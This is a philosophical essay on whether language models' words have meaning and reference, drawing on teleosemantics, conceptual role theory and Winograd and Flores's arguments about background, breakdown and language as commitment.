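Piantadosi and Hill reject the assumption that a word must refer in order to have meaning. "Justice" has no obvious referent, and "perpetual motion machine" can't have one. Even with "postage stamp", nobody has considered everything the term could refer to, since a stamp could be a barcode, or made of glass, or larger than a house. Roughly, something is a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" lies mainly in its connections with "pay", "letter" and "deliver".

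Text is full of information about such connections. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, the octopus has only part of the meaning of "coconut", much as people who knew nothing of chemistry had only part of the meaning of "water". They add that researchers have to examine how a model's internal states affect one another to learn what it means by a word, because neither its training data nor its design can show this.

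If the model's states connect the name "Peano" with Italy, axioms for arithmetic and the late nineteenth century, their role fits Peano. But if the model, like Luke, has learned only the false sentence, their role fits Gödel better. That seems to be the wrong result for Luke, which suggests that role alone doesn't determine reference.

Putnam made the same point with an imaginary planet, Twin Earth, whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same conclusions from the word "water", yet each population was talking about its own liquid. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, since they count reference as one optional part of a word's role. But then the part that connects a word with the world needs a separate explanation, and critics suspect that text-trained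 models lack that part.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a related example to argue that a model's outputs are not sensitive to meaning. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English, and whose texts have the same statistics, but whose words mean wildly different things. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on English. This will not persuade an externalist, because speakers on Earth and Twin Earth are also the same inside their heads, yet their words refer to different things because their histories differ. It is also doubtful that wildly different meanings could produce the same statistics, if those statistics depend on what people are writing about.

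### What a state was selected to track

Smoke carries information about fire, but it doesn't represent fire, and it can't be wrong. Teleosemantic theories therefore require a representation to also have the function of carrying its information, a function it gets from evolution or learning. This function makes error possible. For example, evolution kept certain neurons in the visual cortex because they respond to edges, so when one of them fires with no edge in view, it misrepresents what is there.

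Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this theory to language models. They don't consider it an obstacle that information reaches a model through people's writing. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it through a similar chain of testimony. The function that the theory requires is harder to find. In its first stage of training, a network succeeds when it predicts the next token, whether or not the text is true. If Luke's article is in the training data, the network's error falls when it attributes Gödel's theorem to Peano.

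Coelho Mollo and Millière find a solution in the later stage of training, when people rate a model's answers. Raters follow instructions that usually include truthfulness, so the training depends partly on facts about the world. A rater who knows some logic will mark down the sentence about Peano. The model's states then acquire the function of helping to produce true statements, and a model that still prints the sentence has misrepresented Peano. They think that examples in a user's prompt, such as Patel and Pavlick's colour codes, can sometimes give a model a temporary function of this kind without ratings.

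Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, objects that this later training mainly controls a model's output and changes its internal representations little. He notes that earlier models without such training had similar abilities with language. This objection would be decisive if the theory were about how much the states change, but selection can also preserve existing states. If training on ratings keeps a state because it helps the model give true answers, the state may gain a new function without changing.

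A bigger difficulty is that raters reward what they believe to be true, so a rater who has read the same article as Luke will reward the false sentence. This makes it unclear whether the model's function is to say true things or to say things that raters accept. The two differ when raters are wrong, and a defender of the theory needs a reason to choose the first.

### The argument that the outputs mean nothing

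Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue from two premises: words have literal meaning only if the right intentions and beliefs lie behind them, and a language model cannot plausibly have these.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so the others think she has said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think she has said something false, because she meant the animal. They extend the point to all words, arguing that any string of sounds or letters could belong to countless possible languages, so a speaker needs at least an implicit grasp of which conventions she is following.

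The bat example shows that a speaker's intentions can determine which of a word's two existing meanings applies, but not that the word has no meaning when nobody chooses between them. Extending the argument to all words shows that people's intentions are needed to create conventions, but it is a further claim that everything that produces a sentence must have intentions too. A railway station computer may assemble "The train to Leeds is eleven minutes late" from recordings without anyone intending that particular sentence, yet the announcement is false if the train is on time.

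Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that engineers intended the recordings to work this way. They similarly allow that a photocopy keeps the meaning of the original because the copier preserves the text. A language model recombines its training text much more freely, so it is less clear that its output still reflects anybody's intentions. But its developers do intend it to produce English, and that kind of intention may be enough.

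To support the second premise, they argue that a model's input already leaves out meaning. Tokens often don't correspond to meaningful units, and "bat" gets the same vector whether it means the animal or the equipment. The initial vector is the same, but, as Schüle notes, the network then represents the word differently in different contexts.

They also point out that the same type of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and that nothing in it marks its vectors as standing for words. But the nerve impulses that reach the brain from the ear aren't labelled as sound either. They further argue that training aims only at predicting tokens, so if a model has any intention, it is to predict the next one. Piantadosi and Hill would reply that we can't tell from the aim of training which internal states it produced. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but it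 produced people who can talk about things unrelated to reproduction, such as trains.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an implicit intention only as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. Sita intends to talk about the animal because her thought about the animal explains her words. If a language model has a state that stands for the animal, and that state leads it to print "bat", the model seems to meet their account's requirements too. But they deny that any of its states stands for anything except tokens. So the second premise depends partly on which theory of representation is correct and partly on what is inside the networks. Van Duijn and colleagues report a similar view from Pavlick, who holds that researchers should settle the question by studying the models' representations and not by thought experiments alone.

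If the argument succeeds, "Peano" in a model's output refers to nobody, and the sentence containing the name is neither true nor false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say it seems otherwise because readers give the words an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. They think the pretence is worthwhile because people can learn true things from it. An awkward consequence of their view is that a chatbot that sends a traveller to the wrong station hasn't, strictly speaking, told her anything false.

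### Borrowed grounding and referential profiles

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models don't solve the grounding problem but circumvent it, by using text whose authors had already connected their words with the world. They compare two ways of answering a question. For a person in situation $h$, let $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ be the set of propositions that a well-informed reader could draw from reliable texts, and let $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ be the set that a person would draw from the model's output. The model is reliable in that situation if

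$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

that is, if it adds nothing that the texts don't support. Air Canada's chatbot failed this test when it described a refund policy for bereaved passengers that the airline didn't have. The test measures faithfulness to a body of texts and not truth. A payment company's support chatbot that gives correct programming advice also fails it, because the company's documents don't cover programming.

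In Floridi and colleagues' diagram, an arrow for experience connects people directly with the world, but no such arrow leads from the model. They conclude that a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", but doesn't learn that Paris is the capital of France. However, they assume the arrow's absence rather than derive it from the diagram. Luke has no direct experience of Peano either, so his case shows that a particular word can refer without such experience. Floridi and colleagues can answer that Luke has plenty of other experience to build on, and that he can be held responsible for what he asserts, which they think a model can't be.

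They allow that a model's words might refer derivatively, through the people who wrote its training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that the connection depends on those people. In their view, this dependence explains how the model's states come to have meaning, but doesn't imply that the meaning exists only for people who read the model's output. The two sides agree about most of the facts but disagree about whether a connection inherited from other people can count as the model's own.

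Rhee thinks both sides oversimplify reference by treating it as a link between one word and one thing. People connect "Paris" with the French capital, the Louvre, the 2015 attacks and perhaps a childhood trip. They can also distinguish it from Paris, Texas, and correct someone who calls it the capital of Germany. Rhee calls this organized set of connections, distinctions and corrections a referential profile. Two people can have quite different profiles for Paris and still talk about the same city, as long as the profiles overlap enough. Rhee argues that training turns the traces of such profiles in text into numerical patterns, and that context determines which pattern becomes active, so "The Louvre is located in" activates a different part of the profile than "Paris, Texas" does.

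Rhee's proposal helps explain how a model distinguishes the two cities called "Paris", which the historical theory can't explain alone because a chain of uses leads from the string to both. But an equally well-organized profile on Twin Earth would belong to a different city, so a profile's organization doesn't determine which city it refers to. Rhee accepts that the connection with the world comes from human practice, and claims only a derivative form of reference for models. The proposal is therefore better as an account of how a model uses inherited reference than as an argument that it has any.

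### Training on images and on task success

Captioned photographs would remove one of the octopus's limitations, because after seeing enough of them it could pick out a coconut. Piantadosi and Hill would count this as a richer meaning, and they report that models trained on images as well as text match human judgements better. Pictures would make less difference to whether "Peano" refers to Peano. A portrait would add a causal route from the man to the model, but according to the historical theory, text already provides one.

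Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a model that trains by predicting the next few seconds of the recordings. The model would link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the feeling of a kick. But like a language model, it would only be predicting records of other people's contact with the world. On their theory, it would still need the function of representing the world accurately for its words to refer to things.

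Floridi and colleagues go further and say that photographs, and even a robot's sensor readings, are only representations, as text is. This argument risks applying to people too, because the eye also converts light into signals before the brain can use it. They answer that people have experience of the world and not just data about it. In that case their objection is that models lack experience, and it would apply however good the models' cameras were.

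Training on task success bears most directly on the theory of selection. When a computer runs a program the model has written, the result of the tests doesn't depend on what a human rater believes. A state in the model can therefore acquire the function of helping to work out what a program will do, without the uncertainty that raters introduce. But such a state tracks only the behaviour of programs, so success at programming gives the model no new connection with Peano or with coconuts.

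Training a model on the results of its own actions could extend this to other things. Carta and colleagues trained language models by trial and error in interactive environments. Floridi and colleagues grant that such training improves the match between words and actions within a limited domain, but deny that it grounds the words, since the system still processes digital representations. On the theory of selection, the words could refer to the objects in that domain, since training would have preserved the model's states because they tracked those objects. SHRDLU's word "block" was also connected with objects in a small simulated world, but Winograd had programmed that connection himself.

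## Winograd and Flores on background, breakdown and representation

When Winograd connected SHRDLU's word "block" to objects in its simulated world, he also decided what that world would contain. Each block had a shape, size, colour and position, but none had a weight and none could break. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, Winograd and Flores (1986) argued that anyone who writes such a program must make such decisions, and that these decisions keep the program from understanding language. By "understanding" they mainly meant competent use, including responding sensibly in situations nobody foresaw.

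### Why Winograd changed his mind

In *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (Vendelø, 2002), Winograd said he went into artificial intelligence because he wanted to know how language works, and that he had no philosophical commitment to the field. He recalled that people at MIT built things to see what they would do and spent little time on theory.

This changed after Winograd moved to Stanford in 1973 and met Flores, who had been minister of economics and of finance in Salvador Allende's government in Chile. Flores spent three years in prison after the coup against Allende. The new government would release him only if he had a job abroad, so two Stanford professors found him one in the computer science department. Winograd, who was in the same department, first heard of Flores when a Chilean scientist asked how he was. Flores gave Winograd a book on the philosophy of science, and their conversations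 about it led to a paper and eventually a book. Winograd also credited his conversations with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of artificial intelligence.

Winograd was troubled by the problem of common sense in his own field. Schank's program had a script for what happens in restaurants, but a man may also walk into a restaurant to use the telephone, and the script has no rule for when it applies. In an essay in Informatica's *Mind <> Computer* (1995), Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus quote Winograd on the difficulty of formalizing the common-sense background that determines which scripts and goals are relevant. They report that he "lost faith" in artificial intelligence and began teaching Martin Heidegger's philosophy in his computer science courses.

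Researchers in the 1970s hoped to make small worlds like SHRDLU's more realistic and then combine them. The Dreyfus brothers thought this was a mistake, because business or the theatre makes sense only in light of concerns that people already share. Combining a program that has facts about blocks with one that has facts about prices would not produce a program that can tell why someone would return a block to the shop.

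### Heidegger and the hammer

Heidegger held that people are always already in the middle of something, a condition he called thrownness. They don't begin as observers who form a picture of the world and then decide what to do. For example, a waiter is carrying three plates when a customer suddenly pushes back her chair. He can't stop to list his options, and if he does nothing he will walk into her.

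O'Malley (1988), in *Book Reviews*, explains Heidegger's example of a person hammering in a nail. The person needs no explicit representation of the hammer, because their ability comes from familiarity with hammering. They attend to the nail, or to the shelf they are putting up. If the head of the hammer comes loose, they notice the hammer as an object, with a handle that is too thin for its head. Winograd and Flores call such an interruption a breakdown, and argue that people represent things as objects with properties when one occurs.

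SHRDLU, by contrast, begins with a list of objects and properties and has to derive every action from it. A person needs that kind of description only when something goes wrong.

Heidegger's hammer example describes what hammering is like for the person doing it. It shows that a skilled person doesn't consciously consult a description of the hammer, but it leaves open whether her brain contains states that represent the hammer's weight and length. Someone who believes that thinking consists in transforming representations can say that most of these representations are unconscious.

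Heidegger also thought that philosophers created a false problem by separating the mind from the world. Immanuel Kant had called it a scandal that nobody could prove the existence of anything outside the mind. Heidegger replied that the scandal was that people kept expecting such a proof. The symbol grounding problem similarly starts by separating symbols from the world. Heidegger's answer is more helpful for people, who have been dealing with things all their lives, than for a program that really does start with only symbols.

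Winograd and Flores also adopted a stronger claim, that the interpreter and what he interprets do not exist independently of each other. Frank (1991), in *Winograd and Realism*, defended Winograd's view as reasonable but reported much opposition to it at Stanford, which he blamed partly on misunderstandings. Winograd and Flores's case against programs doesn't depend on this claim, because a person can believe that hammers would exist without anyone to interpret them and still think that hammering doesn't start from a list of properties.

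### Gadamer and the refrigerator

Hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, began with legal and religious texts whose authors were long dead. Hans-Georg Gadamer, who followed Heidegger, argued that readers can understand a text only through assumptions they already have, most of them inherited from a tradition. He called these assumptions prejudices, in the literal sense of judgements made beforehand. Winograd and Flores accept his view that prejudices are necessary for interpreting anything, and not simply a source of error.

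A note on a shop door says "Back in ten minutes". A customer assumes that the shopkeeper wrote it, that she wrote it just now, and that she will open the shop when she returns. None of this is in the note. If the shelves are empty and the window is dusty, he will conclude that nobody is coming back. He can question any one of his assumptions, but only by relying on others, such as the assumption that dust settles slowly. Winograd and Flores conclude that "our implicit beliefs and assumptions cannot all be made explicit."

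Winograd and Flores call all this the background. Their best-known example is the question "Is there water in the refrigerator?" If a thirsty guest asks, a bottle of water makes the answer yes. An eggplant is mostly water too, but someone who said yes because of it would be joking or being annoying. If someone repairing the refrigerator asks, a puddle under the bottom shelf makes the answer yes, and the bottle is irrelevant.

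A programmer could try to define the relevant kind of water as at least one glassful of drinkable liquid. This definition works for the guest but gives the repairman the wrong answer. The word "water" has its usual meaning in both cases, but the reason for asking differs. Winograd and Flores make the same point about a question concerning a freakish pig. They say that anyone who asked it seriously would have a reason for asking, so the issue would be what answer suits that reason, not whether such an animal is logically possible or precisely what "pig" means.

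O'Malley accepts that language needs a shared background, but she objects that at some point it also has to refer to the world. The example supports her, because whether the guest gets a drink depends on what is in the refrigerator as well as on why he asked. Background helps determine what would make the answer true, and the contents of the refrigerator make it true or false.

### Maturana and the frog

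The Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana supplied the book's account of how a living thing can fit its surroundings without containing a description of them. A new pair of leather shoes pinches, but after a month of walking, the leather has stretched where the foot is wide and the skin has hardened where the shoe rubs. Maturana called this kind of mutual change, which leaves the two fitting each other, structural coupling, though he was concerned with organisms and their surroundings. Someone could work out the shape of the foot from the shoe, but the shoe fits without using a description of the foot.

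Maturana had helped to study the frog's eye, which contains cells that respond strongly to small dark things moving across its view. When these cells respond, the frog snaps and usually catches a fly. An observer who sees both the frog and the fly may say that the frog has a representation of a fly. According to Maturana, this describes the relation between the two from the observer's point of view. Inside the frog there is only activity that the fly set off, and a pellet on a string could have set off the same activity. The frog's nervous system suits a world with flies because frogs and their surroundings affected one another over a long history.

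Colour perception also shows how much the perceiver contributes. *A More General Critique of AI* describes a stick with a white light on one side and a red light on the other. One of the stick's shadows looks green, although neither light is green. A theory that the eye simply copies the colours in front of it can't explain this.

Maturana treated memory in the same way. Many people can enter the code for their front door but have to move their fingers in the air to tell someone what it is. On his view, remembering the code requires being able to enter it again at the door, not keeping a copy of the number. An observer then describes this ability as recalling the number.

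The frog example is a weaker argument against representation than it first appears. The teleosemantic theory also starts from history, but it holds that the frog's state does represent something, because evolution preserved that state for helping frogs catch food. Maturana could accept every biological fact in that account and would still say that the representation belongs to the biologist's description and not to the frog. Winograd and Flores needed only his more modest point that a system can behave appropriately because of its history, without anyone having written down the knowledge it needs.

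### The argument in steps

Put together, the three sources give an argument against programs like SHRDLU:

1. A program works in a domain of objects and properties that its makers fixed.
2. Their choice hides whatever it leaves out.
3. Understanding what people say depends on a background of practices, interests and assumptions.
4. Nobody can state this background fully.
5. A program has only as much background as its makers stated in it.
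6. Therefore, the program does not understand.

The book puts less weight on premise 5 than on the others, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. If a program could acquire a background in some other way, it wouldn't matter that nobody can write one down.

Winograd gave the clearest illustrations in a later essay, *Thinking Machines: Can There Be? Are We?*, which Informatica reprinted. The essay mainly criticizes expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules collected from specialists. Someone who writes rules for dealing with acid spills may not think of rain leaking into the building, or of a mislabeled bottle. If the program has no term for rain, rain can't affect its conclusions, even when rainwater is mixing with the acid.

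People overlook things too, and Gadamer's view implies that they always will. Winograd and Flores call this blindness, and they think any description produces it. But a person at the spill may feel water dripping on her head and start thinking about the roof. When her description of the situation breaks down like this, she can replace it herself, whereas the program's description stays the same until its programmer changes it.

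Winograd illustrated the difficulty of stating the background with the example of a doctor who asks a nurse, "Is the patient eating?" If the doctor is about to examine the patient, he wants to know whether she is having a meal at that moment. If she has anorexia, he may want to know whether she has eaten some minimum amount in the past day. After surgery, he may be asking whether she has taken any food by mouth. The nurse usually gives a suitable answer without consciously choosing among these meanings.

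An expert system might use a single symbol, Eating(x), for all of this. If one specialist writes a rule with meals in mind and another writes a rule with surgery in mind, nobody can predict how the two rules will interact. The programmers can replace the symbol with two more precise ones, Currently-Dining and Taking-Solids, and add a rule that "eating" means Currently-Dining in a context of immediate action. But the program then has to determine whether it is in such a context, and the rule for this will contain new terms that also need interpreting.

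Other researchers thought the background was a very large collection of facts and that the remedy was to type them in. Douglas Lenat started a project to encode the world's knowledge, beginning with about 400 articles from a desk encyclopedia. A large staff would then add "the last 99 percent". The Dreyfus brothers compared such projects with the work of Heidegger's teacher Edmund Husserl, who also believed the background was a system of beliefs and that he could make it explicit. Husserl spent 25 years describing everyday objects, found that he had to include more and more of what people ordinarily take for granted, and at 75 called the work an infinite task.

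Husserl's failure is some evidence that the background is very hard to state, but it doesn't prove that nobody could state it, and a large enough team might get further than one philosopher. Winograd and Flores also had doubts because part of the background is skill, and having a full description of how to ride a bicycle is different from being able to ride one.

Winograd also discussed CADUCEUS, a program for medical diagnosis with 500 disease profiles and 6,500 rules about symptoms. After fifteen years of work it was still not on the market, and according to one report it was right in only 75% of carefully selected cases. Its medical expert believed that adding another 50 diseases would make it practical, which Winograd offered as an example of rule writers hoping that a few more rules would fix a program's shortcomings. But the 75% figure means little without knowing how doctors would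 have done on the same cases, and some of the errors may have come from missing medical facts rather than missing common sense.

### Artificial intelligence as bureaucracy

In the same essay, Winograd compared the techniques of artificial intelligence to bureaucracy, partly as praise. The sociologist Max Weber had argued that bureaucracies were technically superior to older forms of administration because they were precise, fast and consistent, and kept officials' personal feelings out of their work. Bureaucracies achieve this by replacing judgement with written rules. Expert systems have the same advantages, and Winograd thought they worked best in the same conditions, when the situation is stable and exceptions are rare.

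Expert systems also share bureaucracy's weaknesses, because they always do only what their rules require. Suppose a form asks for the applicant's last three addresses, and the applicant has spent ten years on a boat. A sensible clerk will write "boat" in the margin and accept the form, though a clerk who follows the rules exactly will reject it. Sociologists after Weber noticed that organizations depend on such informal knowledge, which is why employees can bring an office to a standstill by doing only what the rules require.

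Winograd found it ironic that Herbert Simon was on both sides of this comparison. In a book on organizations, Simon and James March had described how relying on rules makes officials rigid and causes trouble with clients. Simon was also a founder of artificial intelligence, and he and Allen Newell had proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis. It holds that a machine that manipulates symbols according to rules has everything necessary for general intelligence, including the ability to adapt to its surroundings.

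Rules can also change the people who work under them. If a hospital uses a medical program to evaluate its doctors and ties their pay to the result, the doctors will gradually adjust their work to what the program counts. Suppose it counts tests and prescriptions but has no term for reassuring a frightened patient. Doctors who spend time on reassurance will look less productive.

Winograd worried most about the loss of responsibility. The person who writes a rule can't answer for its effects in situations she couldn't foresee, and the person who applies it didn't write it and may not know how the program reached its answer. When something goes wrong, the person using the program can say "That's what the knowledge base says," much as a clerk says "I just follow the rules."

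This complaint is about who is answerable, not about competent use, so better performance wouldn't remove it. Even if a program diagnosed every patient correctly, the question of who is answerable for the diagnoses would remain. But a hospital can be liable for a mistake even if no single employee made a bad decision, and the same law can cover a mistake by its software. The comparison with bureaucracy is a reason to assign responsibility deliberately, since it won't fall to anyone by default.

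### Objections from the field

In April 1986, John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, wrote *Winograd's vagueness*, a short note about the book (McCarthy, 1986). He said he would defend the rationalistic orientation, the book's name for the view behind programs like SHRDLU, if Winograd had bothered to present some of the attack on it. But he admitted that some of the examples were a problem for existing formal methods. He especially liked the water in the refrigerator, the frog and the hammer.

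McCarthy thought that two newer methods might deal with them. One was non-monotonic reasoning, in which a program draws a conclusion by default and can withdraw it when given more information. For example, a program told that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety can fly, but changes its answer when told that Tweety is a penguin. Similarly, it could assume that a question about water is about drinking water until it is told that the person asking repairs refrigerators. The other method was to represent contexts formally, so that a rule could include the context in which it applies.

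These methods would handle the refrigerator case once someone had thought of both the guest and the repairman. Winograd replies to such proposals by pointing to the regress in the patient case, where the program still has to recognize which context it is in. McCarthy could answer that a program only needs to recognize contexts about as well as people do. Neither could settle that by argument, because it depends on how well such a program would work.

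In 1987 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed four reviews of the book under its title, by André Vellino, Mark Stefik and Daniel Bobrow (jointly), Lucy Suchman, and William Clancey. Bobrow had worked on language programs at MIT before Winograd did, and Clancey had built expert systems. Clancey had issued his review as a Stanford report in 1986, with the subtitle "a favorable interpretation". He read the book as an attack on illusions about technology rather than on technology itself.

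Winograd and Flores (1987) replied in the same issue with *On "Understanding Computers and Cognition"*. They observed that the reviewers had understood the book in radically different ways, and they took this as an example of their own theory. In their view, a text evokes an understanding that depends partly on what the reader already brings to it, rather than carrying information from writer to reader. They also denied that background is a set of beliefs and dispositions that someone could list, and they thought it foolish to ignore the power of the rationalistic tradition merely because nobody could define it precisely.

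Winograd and Flores's reply about the reviewers is a little too convenient. Their theory predicts that readers will differ, but so does the simpler explanation that parts of the book are unclear. The theory also doesn't show that the critical readings were mistaken. O'Malley, who found the book stimulating but disappointing, thought that it caricatured research on language and so attacked a straw man. Different backgrounds may explain why she disagreed with Winograd and Flores, but deciding who was right requires comparing the book's account with the research itself.

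Thomas Gordon, a lawyer who worked on artificial intelligence in Germany, tried to use Winograd and Flores's own philosophy against them. *Artificial Intelligence: A Hermeneutic Defense* (Gordon 1992) argues that if words have no meaning apart from a context, neither does "intelligence". Winograd and Flores nevertheless restrict the word to human intelligence and then deny that machines can have it. Gordon thought they should have given up the general question of whether machines can be intelligent. Legislators write "reasonable cause" into a statute without defining it, and courts decide what it covers case by case. He wanted people to judge computer systems the same way, by asking whether a particular system suits a particular purpose.

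The book is closer to Gordon's position than he acknowledges. Winograd and Flores write in their opening pages that they want to dissolve the question "Can computers think?" instead of answering it. Their examples of failure also don't depend on a definition of intelligence. If a program confuses two senses of "eating" and a patient gets a meal just before surgery, the program has failed at its task whether or not anyone calls it intelligent.

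Gordon's objection is more damaging to the unqualified conclusion that programs don't understand. By the book's own standards, the meaning of "understand" should also depend on who is asking and why. If a passenger asks whether a ticket machine understands "return", she wants to know whether she will get the right ticket, and the answer may well be yes. She would be asking a different question if she wanted to know whether the machine understood why she was in a hurry.

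### Impossibility or the limit of a method

O'Malley complained that the book never makes clear whether stating the whole background is logically impossible or merely too much work. These two claims support different conclusions.

The logical version relies on the regress. Every statement needs a background for its interpretation, so no collection of statements can include all of its own background. This seems right, but if people understood only by following stated rules, the regress would stop them from understanding anything too. They avoid it because at some point they simply respond, as the nurse does. Machines also respond at some point without consulting a further rule, as a thermostat does when it switches on the heating without interpreting an instruction. The regress therefore shows that understanding can't consist entirely of stated rules. To conclude that no machine can understand,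 one would also have to show that machines can respond appropriately only by following stated rules about the subject, which is premise 5 in a more general form.

In the practical version of the argument, the background is too large and too much a matter of skill for programmers to write down. The history of expert systems supports this version, but it is also weaker, because understanding doesn't require the whole background. A tourist and a shopkeeper with very different backgrounds can still agree on the price of an umbrella. A program with part of the background might understand some things, or understand them well enough for some purposes. Its makers would have to find out where it fails, and the failures may be dangerous. Winograd's example is a nuclear power plant in which one system fails during the periodic test of the emergency system, while the backup is out of order and no rule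 covers the combination.

Winograd's own conclusion was narrower. In his essay he asked whether artificial intelligence is inherently impossible or just "fiendishly difficult", and answered that it depends on what "machine" means. If a machine is any physical thing that obeys the laws of nature, brains are machines and some machines are intelligent. He thought there was good reason for scepticism if the word means a physical symbol system in Newell and Simon's sense. He added that the blindness of rule-based programs need not affect a system that developed through situated experience, although he considered the neural networks of the time an unproved hypothesis.

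Dreyfus once compared artificial intelligence to alchemy. Winograd pointed out that the alchemists were right that lead could be turned into gold, since a particle accelerator can do it, but wrong to think they were close to doing it. He suspected that AI researchers were making the same mistake.

He still held this view when Vendelø interviewed him in 2000. He believed that thinking is a purely mechanical process in the brain, but he did not believe that thinking about a dog activates something like a computer's symbol for a dog. He saw no limit in principle to what artificial systems could achieve, but he thought the basic science was missing and would come from biology. He said that if he were starting out again, he might well choose biology or neuroscience.

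## Winograd and Flores on language as commitment

The argument from background allows for a machine that acquires its background in some other way. *Understanding Computers and Cognition* contains a second argument, about understanding in the sense of caring and being answerable, that seems to rule out even such a machine. Winograd and Flores write, in a passage reproduced on the university course page *Creativity And Commitment*, that "a computer can never enter into a commitment", although it can convey the commitments of its designers.

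In steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. To say something is to act, and speakers take on commitments by doing it.
2. Understanding a language includes being able to take on such commitments and answer for them.
3. A computer cannot do this.
4. Therefore, a computer does not understand language.

None of the premises involves explicit rules, so if they are true of SHRDLU, they are probably true of a language model too, regardless of how it learned to write.

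### Speech acts

The first premise comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that many utterances don't describe anything. A registrar who says "I pronounce you husband and wife" is not reporting a marriage but bringing one about. Her words can misfire, for example if she has no licence, but they aren't true or false in any simple sense. Searle, a few years before he wrote about the Chinese room, sorted what people do with utterances into five kinds. Winograd (1987), in *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*, adopted his list:

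| Kind of act | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | Commits herself to something's being true | "The invoice went out on Monday." |
| Directive | Tries to get the hearer to do something | "Please send it again." |
| Commissive | Commits herself to a future action | "I'll send it tonight." |
| Declaration | Makes something so by saying it | "You're hired." |
| Expressive | Expresses a state of mind | "I'm sorry it was late." |

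The kind of speech act depends on the context as well as the words. Winograd pointed out that "a dollar" is a promise if it answers the question "Can you give me anything?", and that "It's time for lunch" may be a statement or an instruction, depending on who says it to whom. The hearer also has to know about the act, so someone who mutters an apology that nobody hears hasn't apologized.

The first entry in the table is the most important for computers. An ordinary statement commits the speaker to its truth, so promises aren't the only statements that involve commitment. If a host says there is water in the refrigerator and the guest finds only an eggplant, the guest can fairly ask what the host was talking about. Winograd and Flores concluded that a speaker must be capable of commitment even to make a true statement. That would mean SHRDLU never stated anything, even when the sentences it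 printed about its blocks were correct.

### The conversation for action

Requests and promises usually belong to a longer exchange, which Winograd and Flores called a conversation for action. Suppose Ana, who runs a chain of shops, writes to Ben in accounts: "Can you send me the March sales figures by Thursday?"

Ana's request has conditions of satisfaction, meaning what would count as Ben doing what she asked. Ben can promise, decline, or make a counter-offer, such as "Friday, if you want the returns taken out." Ana can withdraw the request before he answers. If he makes a counter-offer, she can accept it, drop the matter, or counter with "Thursday, and leave the returns in."

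Once they agree, Ben is committed to giving Ana the figures. The next step in the conversation is his report that he has finished, not the work of adding up the sales. Ana may open the file, find that it leaves out the shops in Ireland, and reject the report, which puts Ben back where he was after promising. He may object that she never mentioned Ireland. Winograd thought that such disagreements could always arise, because the conditions of satisfaction depend on how each party interprets the request. When Ana accepts the corrected file, the conversation is complete. If she says nothing for a week, both of them may take her silence as acceptance.

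Either of them can also back out after the promise. Ben may write that he can't do it after all, or Ana may tell him she no longer needs the figures. The conversation is then complete in the sense that neither is waiting for the other, but Ben has not satisfied the request.

Winograd and Flores drew all this as a diagram, with circles for the states of the conversation and lines between them for the speech acts. The diagram leaves out what Ana and Ben are thinking. It also leaves out what Ben ought to do and what happens to him if he breaks his word, which Winograd considered important but outside the formal scheme. A fairly simple program could make every move in the diagram, so if a computer can't enter into a commitment, the reason must lie in the consequences that the diagram omits.

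### The Coordinator

Winograd and Flores proposed software that left all interpretation of requests to people. In The Coordinator, a message system for office computers sold by Action Technologies, Ana would write to Ben by choosing "Request" from a menu, filling in his name and a topic, and typing anything she liked under the prompt "What is your request?" The program didn't analyse her text, so "Noon?" would be enough if she and Ben often had lunch together. It then asked for optional dates for Ben's answer, for completion and for an alert.

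Ben's menu offered "Promise", "Counter-offer" and "Decline", along with "Report-completion" in case he had already done the work. If he chose "Promise", the program wrote "I promise to do as you request", which he could edit or send as it was. After that, "Decline" disappeared from his menu, though he could still cancel, with or without making a new promise. The menu also had "Free-form" for comments and questions, and "Commit-to-commit" for messages such as "I'll let you know by Thursday if I can do it."

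The program filed messages by conversation, so Ben could call up everything he had promised, or everything due on a given day. The software could not make him keep his word. It carried and recorded commitments he and Ana made, which is the role Winograd and Flores allow a computer in their book.

### Suchman's objection

Suchman, who worked at Xerox, thought that this kind of record-keeping disciplined the people who had to use it. In *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993), she first questioned whether speech comes in such categories at all. Studies of recorded conversations had found that the hearer's response partly settles what a speaker means. Ana might write "Any news on March?" without having decided whether she wants the figures or just to know roughly when they will be ready, and Ben's answer might decide it. In the Coordinator, she labels the message before he has seen it. Suchman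 compared this labelling to a system that trained painters to follow a simple scheme of primary colours.

Suchman was also concerned with who chooses the categories. The sociologist Harvey Sacks had described young drivers who called themselves "hotrodders". Adults had classified them as teenagers, and they responded by creating their own category and enforcing its standards on one another. An office worker using the Coordinator has to describe his conversations in someone else's categories, which creates a record that colleagues can use against him. Suchman noticed that Flores, Winograd and their colleagues recommended the program as a remedy for a "panicked, confused atmosphere", yet reported the most success in organizations where people were already confident of their position and power. Reports from the field described users who took up some features and ignored others. She suggested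 that the program owed its success more to this adaptability than to the theory behind it.

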